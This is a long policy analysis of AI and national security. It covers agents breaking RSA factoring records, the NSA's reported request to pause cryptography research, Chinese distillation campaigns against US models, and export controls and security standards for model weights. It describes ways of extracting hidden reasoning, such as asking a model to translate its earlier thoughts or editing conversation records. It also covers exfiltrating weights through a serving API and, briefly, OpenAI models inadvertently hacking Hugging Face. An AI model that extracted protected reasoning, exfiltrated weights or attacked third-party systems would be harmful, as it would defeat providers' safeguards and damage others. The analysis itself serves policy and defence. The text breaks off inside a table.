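Some attacks require both a model and the user's own chips. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure because nobody knows a fast way to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Cryptographers measure progress in factoring on a list of public challenge numbers. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that factoring one of them, an 829-bit number, took about 2,700 core-years (one processor core working for 2,700 years) across tens of thousands of machines.

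That record stood for more than six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, as he records in *RSA-896* (2026). According to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the type of chip used for AI, and the work ran on idle machines.

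The standard formula for the method implies that factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. With the software and processors of 2020, that would be about 18,000 core-years. One of the September factorisations took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth around $400,000 at market prices. If the GPUs were comparable to H100s, a Chinese company could repeat it in under a week with the 760 H100s that BIS now lets it rent without a licence.

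Neither the model nor the chips would have achieved anything alone, so splitting the credit between them by percentage would be arbitrary. Skilled labour was the scarce input. Large companies had owned suitable GPUs for years without anyone using them to break the record, and the factoring software was free. The agents supplied the labour needed to combine the two. For an organisation that already had chips, model access made the difference. Once the adapted software exists, though, anyone with a copy can run it without the model.

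Chips matter more for the next target, the 1,024-bit keys that some old equipment still uses. Factoring one takes about thirty times as much work as factoring an 896-bit key. At the September rate, 760 GPUs would need at least six months for one key, while 10,000 could finish in two to six weeks. The chip rules therefore hinder this attack, but models can reduce the number of chips required. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor such keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them.

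Most current RSA systems use 2,048-bit keys. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that factoring such a key is 35 billion times harder than the September record. It calls that record "faster engineering, not a math break". Only better mathematics, not more GPUs, could close a gap that large.

### The NSA's request

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, announced with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed mathematical discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers.

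A day later the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the story relied on unnamed sources and that none of the parties had confirmed or denied it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause but could not establish whether every company complied. He writes that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

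In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses that do not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods, and are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. They announced no pause and argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have a commercial reason to resist a pause, but they have a point, since Chinese laboratories employ capable mathematicians and have strong models.

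The episode supports premise 1 more strongly than any misuse case does, because the companies found something that was not in the public literature. It gives less support to a rule on foreign customers. The models were unreleased, and officials were reportedly worried about theft from the laboratories, which a ban on foreign accounts would not prevent. The new safeguards on commercial models apply equally to American and foreign users.

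### Objections and replies

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. In an August letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to get good at attacking ciphers, because the world is choosing new ones anyway. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* recommends prioritising monitoring, security and defensive tools over attempts to deny access.

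Relying on defenders is a problem because they are slow. President Trump's June order gives federal agencies until 2035 to switch to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, the NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later. Giving vetted defenders early access, as OpenAI arranged with Astra, would make better use of the time before these changes are finished than a ban by nationality, which would also shut out hospitals and software companies in friendly countries.

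Attackers exploit only a small percentage of the flaws recorded each year, so sceptics about cyber risk also argue that a model that finds thousands more might change little. But attackers have often left flaws unused because they lacked the time and skill to turn them into working attacks, and the Changsha group automated that work. Still, the number of flaws is a poor measure of harm. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, not new flaws, and Anthropic considers the general speeding up of attacks a bigger danger than the mass production of exploits.

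Another objection, which the evidence largely supports, is that criminals at home are as dangerous as foreigners. According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic's September report shows that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Some incidents had no hostile user. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The case for treating foreigners differently depends on what happens after an attack. American police can arrest a hacker in Ohio, but a Russian intelligence officer has a government to protect him and can keep attacking. That is an argument for screening out a fairly small group of state-backed users, not all foreigners.

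Finally, safeguards already stop a good deal of misuse. Anthropic says they greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker, and its classifiers kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. It is encouraging that no hacking through Fable and Mythos is known, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and the disputed safeguard failure in Fable 5 was serious enough to prompt the June order. Banned users can also return, as the operator of the virologists' platform did within days.

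Safeguards on one model also don't stop people from misusing another. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that when Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told an open-weight Chinese model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, the model answered. The answer might not have worked in a laboratory, but for someone who can get it, a refusal from Claude matters only if Claude's help would have been better.

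## Copying a model through its answers

An AI company can collect the answers of a rival's model and train its own model on them. It then keeps some of the rival model's abilities even after the rival closes its account. American officials and AI companies say that Chinese developers have done this on an industrial scale, and that it weakens the chip controls. The evidence of copying is strong, but the public evidence does not show how much copying has contributed to Chinese models.

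### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner recounts in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). They wanted a small, cheap model (the student) to behave like a large one (the teacher). A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a student trained by the original method learns to match all of them. Write *p*<sub>T</sub>(*y*) for the teacher's probability that the next token is *y*, and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*) for the student's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

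*L* = −Σ *p*<sub>T</sub>(*y*) log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. *L* is smallest when the two models' probabilities are the same.

A company copying a rival's commercial model usually gets only the text of each answer. It therefore trains its own model, the student, to give a high probability to each token that the rival's model, the teacher, produced. This means reducing −log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*), where *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token *y*. With enough answers, the student's probabilities come to match the teacher's, because tokens the teacher rates as more likely appear more often in its answers. But a single token carries much less information than a full set of probabilities, so the copier needs a lot of text.

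The copier first picks an ability, such as repairing faulty code, and writes many prompts that call for it. Software sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the replies. The copier then throws out the bad replies, for example by running the code against tests, and trains the student on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

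Copiers particularly want the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers. Providers often hide the trace or show only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to reconstruct it by giving Claude a finished answer and asking for the reasoning that might have led to it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where the student model attempts tasks itself and training reinforces whatever led to its well-graded attempts.

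Much distillation is ordinary and permitted. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and companies mostly accept it when academics distil their commercial models for research. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. Distillation becomes covert when a competitor hides its identity to evade such terms or a ban on customers in its country. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

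### What a copy lacks

Copying a model through its answers yields an approximation of its behaviour on the kinds of questions the copier asked, whereas stealing its weights yields the whole model, including abilities its developer never noticed. The copier also needs a capable model to start from, because a few billion tokens of answers can't replace the trillions of words from which a model first learns language and facts. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a model wholesale. The White House memorandum that condemned the practice in April also acknowledged that the copies do not match the original's full performance, Asia Times reports.

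Copies may also lack the original model's refusals. A developer who wants useful training data has good reason to discard the replies in which Claude declined to help. Anthropic warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that publishing their weights would spread dangerous abilities beyond any government's control.

That warning is more convincing for hacking than for biology. If Claude refuses to answer questions about making pathogens, the copier can't collect those answers. The skill of finding flaws in programs is harder to withhold because it is much the same as the skill of repairing them, which Claude teaches in millions of innocent exchanges. Anthropic's main example is also about hacking. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

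### The accusations and the evidence for them

The main disclosures began in February 2026, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, The Next Web reports, and wrote to the House committee on competition with China. Anthropic published a more detailed disclosure the same month. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with its models to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

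Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax during its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, but ordinary heavy use would be unlikely to explain these findings.

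A larger case followed in June. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That averages only 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could exceed. A limit on each account's use would therefore have caught little, so the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are working on the same task.

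In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) notes that he did not explain how the government knew. Fable had just come out, so copying it could probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

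The broadest accusation came in September from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). It says that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the "core" of their strategy.

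However, the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory for how any particular model was developed, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

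The accused companies have said little. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne. The Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed are the best evidence from outside the American companies and government. They show that Chinese developers openly train on answers from American models, though on a far smaller scale than in the campaigns Anthropic describes.

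### What 16 million exchanges would cost

The price of copying a model depends on how long the exchanges are, and Anthropic has not published their length. The table compares short questions and answers with programming tasks, in which the customer sends many pages of code with each request. Its figures are based on an assumed price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million returned.

| | Short exchanges | Long programming exchanges |
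|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent, per exchange | 500 | 20,000 |
| Tokens returned, per exchange | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Tokens in 16 million exchanges | 32 billion | 352 billion |
| Total price | $384,000 | $1.44 million |

The 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run described earlier would use 32,500 H100 chips for 90 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. At $3.40 per chip-hour, the rate implied by the estimate for the September factoring record, the run would cost about $240 million. The answers would cost between 0.2% and 0.6% of that, or at most 3% if the copier used a premium model at five times the price.

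The true volume may be larger. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At the table's prices, a trillion tokens would cost $4 million to $12 million.

A large company can easily afford $384,000, but that sum buys only the data for one stage of training. The copier still has to pay for the other stages, including the student's original training. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covers training V3, but the three agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained from American models.

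### Does copying get round the chip controls?

Training a student on the answers takes few chips. Each token requires about six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A trillion-weight student would need about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train on the 32 billion tokens of short exchanges, about 1/500 of the operations used in the frontier run. The 760 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without triggering the November rule could finish this training in about a week. Training on the long exchanges would take the same chips less than three months.

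The student's original training takes much more computation. The same 760 chips would need over ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A copier can avoid that by starting from an open-weight model, as the Shanghai researchers did, so a small group with few chips could use Claude's answers to improve a model that someone else has trained. Reinforcement learning also takes many more chips than simple imitation, because the student has to produce many attempts of its own. The finished model also needs more chips as it serves more customers.

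Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since large-scale copying also needs advanced chips. Anthropic supports those controls, but the accusation against Moonshot fits its argument. Kratsios said Moonshot had also used Nvidia's GB300 servers, either newly acquired or through Thailand. A company that could replace chips with Claude's answers would have had less reason to seek the best servers available.

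Copying a model mostly saves research. American developers spend a lot of computing power finding out which data and methods improve a model, and a rival can skip some of those experiments by training on the finished model's answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query, since the Chinese team can keep training on an American model's solution to a hard problem for as long as it likes. Copying therefore lets a Chinese company do more with the chips it has, though the chip controls still constrain it.

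IAPS therefore wants the White House to deal with distillation and access to chips together. Tighter chip rules would limit how large a model a copier can train and how widely it can offer that model. They would do little against a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on an American model's answers, and only the American provider could stop such a company.

### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

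Opinions differ widely on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, citing advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese companies a clear boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but says the public evidence does not show how central copying is to any particular company.

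The sceptics' best example is DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, about one for every 87 by MiniMax. Sokhansanj infers that DeepSeek's distillation may have been normal industry practice. Elon Musk testified this year that his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some degree, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

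But the number of exchanges with Claude is a poor measure of what DeepSeek learned. Anthropic cannot see what DeepSeek did with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek. A few thousand well-chosen answers can also teach a model more than millions of routine ones. DeepSeek could also have learned from American models indirectly. Just Security describes a "distillation cascade", in which other Chinese developers pick up the copied abilities from published methods and open weights.

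According to 许, Anthropic found in an experiment that a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of the traces solved 71.8%. O'Shei reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security work.

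Those results show that hiding the traces puts a copier at some disadvantage. They do not show what the student model would have scored without Claude's help, which is needed to judge how much of its ability came from Claude. To measure that, researchers would have to train two copies of the same student with the same computing power and give the teacher's answers to only one. Sokhansanj suggests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate this question, and also check whether copying removes safeguards and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same dangerous abilities. The center could do this without any Chinese company's cooperation.

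Copying probably shortens the delay between an American advance and a Chinese equivalent, though by an unknown amount. A developer that copies a model cannot easily surpass it in the copied skills. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

### The case that the harm is commercial

If a Chinese company uses Claude's answers to build a cheaper programming assistant, Anthropic loses customers, but it is hard to see how this threatens national security. Sokhansanj argues that calling it theft would give AI companies new property rights that they don't deserve. Copyright does not cover text written by an AI system without enough human authorship. Patents are a poor fit too, since merely reading answers does not reproduce a patented method. Ordinary answers are not trade secrets, because the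 provider sells them to anyone with an account.

His argument on trade secrets was stronger in July than it is now. He said the case would be different if copiers could get complete hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence then that they could. In a test that O'Shei reports, OpenAI's own attackers extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54% of the time. In its October report, Anthropic also treats reasoning as the data copiers most want, and describes attempts to get it by asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts into another language.

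Existing law covers some of the conduct involved in copying a model. After a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms of service alone generally does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Returning under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might violate it. The Center for Data Innovation points out that prosecutors would still struggle to bring anyone in China to court.

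The companies' complaint is also somewhat hypocritical. They trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying, and several are defending lawsuits over it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers have also begun building products on Chinese open-weight models. However, the makers of those models permit this use, whereas Chinese companies had no such permission for Claude.

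Copying a model can give a hostile government something dangerous even if the copying is legal or the complaints about it are hypocritical. But these objections do affect which copying should concern the US government. Copying is a security problem if it improves a model's ability to attack computer networks, whoever loses money by it. The three agencies also list better customer service among Alibaba's aims, and copying for that purpose is a matter for the companies and the courts.

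### What providers can do

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data because of new defences. New API accounts can no longer edit Claude's record of a conversation. Distillers had done this to trick Claude into revealing its earlier reasoning. Classifiers also look for extraction attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic has closed some of them within two hours. OpenAI made similar changes, and says that attackers' success rate fell from 54% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

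The companies measured these results themselves, and Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. 许 also says the reduction was in reasoning data. Customers who can't see the reasoning traces still get answers, and the student model trained on summaries did fairly well. The new defences should therefore make copying less effective but not end it.

These protections also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. It says the classifiers' false alarm rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean up to a million wrongly flagged requests in every billion. O’Shei objects that hiding an AI agent's reasoning from copiers also makes the agent harder for honest customers to supervise, because they need to read the reasoning to notice when the agent is going wrong. A rule requiring stronger protection would have to account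 for this loss of safety.

The September advisory recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could produce. It also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that models trained on them learn less. This would work against a real copier, but a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

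No provider can solve the problem alone, because a copier shut out of Claude can turn to a less protected model. Companies could warn one another about fraudulent accounts, but their lawyers worry that sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the person who wrote Just Security's article, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Such guidance would be an easy improvement, and Sokhansanj, who opposes treating distillation as theft, also supports it.

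### The government's response

On April 23, the White House promised in a memorandum called NSTM-4 to tell American companies about foreign campaigns to copy their models, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI that also called for protecting models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

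Congress is considering a more forceful proposal, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was introduced on April 15 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week later without opposition. It would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had extracted abilities from American frontier models and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress annually for three years. A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets.

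Just Security sees that discretion as an advantage, because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped copying. The required findings would also be useful in themselves, because one would cover the role of distillation in each company's development, which is the main information missing from the public debate.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics want a narrower bill because they think it relies too heavily on violations of terms of service, private contracts that a company can rewrite whenever it likes. The critics would have the bill require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They would also have the government publish a summary of the evidence against each organisation on the list, so that it does not simply repeat what American AI companies say about their competitors. Both changes would help keep commercial disputes from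 becoming sanctions cases.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Just Security had thought supporters might attach it to the annual defence bill. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that a milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation.

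Sanctions might not deter much. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies with state backing could treat them as a normal business expense. Chinese AI companies already need a licence for advanced American chips wherever they receive them, so putting them on the Entity List would mainly extend the licence requirement to other American goods and software, and warn their business partners. Freezing assets and blocking payments would hurt them more, but would also disrupt American cloud companies that deal with Chinese developers and American firms that have built products on Chinese models.

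### Kimi K3 and the question of banning Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 in July shifted attention from those copying American models to the models they produced. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that it compressed a year's worth of unresolved policy debate "into a single news cycle". Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol but beat every other model it had tested. Anyone could now download a model that, if Kratsios was right, contained some of Fable's abilities.

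Two House committees had already begun an investigation in April into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and said they would look at how copied abilities return to the United States in products that hundreds of thousands of developers use every day.

By October, however, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation or banned Chinese open-weight models outright, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). It was relying on the companies' technical defences, bans on government purchases, and efforts to produce better American open-weight models.

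A general ban would do little to reduce the danger Anthropic describes. A hacker in Russia could still download K3, as could one in Ohio who ignored the law, and copies already downloaded would keep working. The ban would mainly stop law-abiding American companies and researchers from using the models and reduce the Chinese developers' American income, which might discourage some copying. Bans on government purchases are easier to defend because an agency may have its own reasons to distrust a Chinese model, such as hidden flaws or political bias, whether or not its developer copied another company's model.

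Protecting an American model before anyone copies it would do more than restricting access afterward, because once the copy's weights are public, no later rule on access to the original can take back what the copy has learned. Rules on distillation therefore have to work through the provider while the copying is going on, by having it detect linked accounts, withhold reasoning traces and check the identity of heavy users. None of these measures depends on whether the law counts a model's answers as an export.

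## Controls on the weights themselves

Someone who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, whereas training on its answers produces only an approximation. Of all the forms of model access, obtaining the weights most resembles what export law already controls. A company that emails jet engine drawings to a customer abroad has exported them, just as if it had shipped them on paper. Weights are also a file that one party gives to another, so a licensing officer can ask who will receive the file, where they will store it and who else could access it.

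Weights are easier to copy than most controlled goods. A smuggler who diverts a chip has only that chip, but someone who obtains a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes. The trillion-weight model described earlier takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. When BIS first controlled weights, it warned that they "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and that a terrorist group with one copy could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

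Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared weights to missile blueprints in a statement welcoming the control. If anything, the comparison is too mild, since a blueprint is useless without a factory and weights need only a couple of servers. But stolen weights become outdated, because the thief doesn't get later versions of the model as a paying customer does.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

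BIS created the entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, in its January 2025 diffusion framework. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS used the amount of training computation as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It exempted models below the threshold because their weights were already in data centres around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

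Published weights were exempt, and so were the weights of any closed model weaker than the best published one. Let *N* be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model, judged on a range of common benchmarks. A closed model then came under control only if its training used at least

*T* = max(10<sup>26</sup>, *N*)

operations. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would be free to leave the country. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was available for download. This is the marginal-risk argument written into a regulation, and it had a curious effect. The definition did not ask who had published the open model, so a Chinese developer could have lifted American controls on American models by releasing a strong one of its own.

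Developers could also train published weights further without making the resulting weights subject to the controls, provided the extra training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of *N*, whichever was higher.

Counting operations left a gap for distillation. BIS excluded the collection and curation of training data from the count, so a developer could arguably have used a controlled model to write millions of training examples, trained a smaller model on them, and exported the smaller model freely. Training on another model's answers takes only a tiny fraction of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

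The entry also applied to some weights produced abroad. If a foreign company trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to American export rules, BIS claimed authority over the weights wherever they went. A Chinese firm that trained such a model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia would, in principle, have needed an American licence to transfer the weights to China.

### Who could have received controlled weights

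BIS required a licence for every destination in the world and then made exceptions for the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The full text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, produced roughly this scheme:

| Recipient | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| A company headquartered in the US or a partner country, storing the weights anywhere except Macau or an arms-embargoed country | No licence, if the storage site met the security conditions |
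| The same company, at a site in a partner country that did not meet them | Licence required, normally granted |
| A company headquartered anywhere else, such as India or Brazil | Licence required, normally refused |
| Any company storing the weights in China | Licence required, normally refused |
| A foreign permanent employee of an American or partner-country company | No licence for access at work |
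| The general public, through publication | No control |

The exemption for employees answers the objection that controlling weights would keep foreign staff out of the laboratories that hired them. BIS waived the deemed-export rule for permanent regular employees of such companies, so the foreign engineer in San Francisco described earlier would have needed no licence.

The security conditions required the storage site to meet the standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within fifteen minutes. Operators had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. They also had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude anyone who had worked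 for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

To address slow leaks, one condition required the operator to limit how fast data could leave through each interface that touched the weights. Any interface fast enough to leak them within six months had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. The sixteen-chip copy described earlier produces at most about 13 kilobytes of text a second, so a thief who disguised the weights as ordinary answers would need about two and a half years. But a service running 1,800 copies sends out a terabyte of text in about twelve hours, so a limit on total traffic would not be enough, and the operator would have to limit each account or connection.

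These conditions were probably the most useful part of the entry, but they applied only to exported weights. A developer serving European customers from Dublin would have had to protect the copy in Dublin. If it had kept the weights in California, it would have exported nothing, and 4E091 would not have required it to protect them.

### How the entry ended

According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the diffusion framework took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, or until January 15, 2026 for some provisions. On May 13, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department issued a press release saying that it planned to rescind and replace the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. Many accounts say that the administration repealed the framework that month, but it had only announced that it would.

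4E091 stayed on the books because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies were left to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. BIS sent the White House a final rule on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had said this rule would rescind "portions" of the framework and introduce a simpler system for deploying American AI abroad.

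BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. So when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, the regulations still contained a licence requirement for model weights that the department had promised not to enforce. BIS did not remove the whole framework. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips.

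In the summary of the November rule, BIS presented the deletion as a formality, writing that the framework "has never been enforced" and that the agency was formalising the decision of May 2025. In May, BIS had said that the framework would burden American companies, hold back innovation and offend dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier. Those are mostly complaints about the worldwide chip quotas. BIS did not address whether weights are dangerous to export in either explanation, and its press release on the November rule does not mention them. The removal is therefore poor evidence that the government examined the risk from weights and found it small.

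Some controls on weights remain. Unpublished technology in the United States is subject to the EAR even when no entry on the control list describes it, so a company still needs a licence to send weights to an organisation on the Entity List, to Iran or North Korea, or to anyone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction. The general duty to ask BIS before sending the strongest models abroad has gone, and so have the security conditions. A company could now put a frontier model's weights in a poorly guarded data centre in a friendly country without asking. BIS is still taking comments on the November rule, so supporters of a narrower entry can still propose one.

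### Guarding weights against theft

A licence requirement does not stop someone from stealing model weights. Stealing them was already a crime under laws on hacking, trade secrets and economic espionage, and putting them on a control list adds little to the existing penalties, which a foreign intelligence service can ignore. Whether a theft succeeds depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

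The usual scale for measuring the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation study by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. They catalogued 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery, and set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually defeat | Resources behind one attack |
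|---|---|---|
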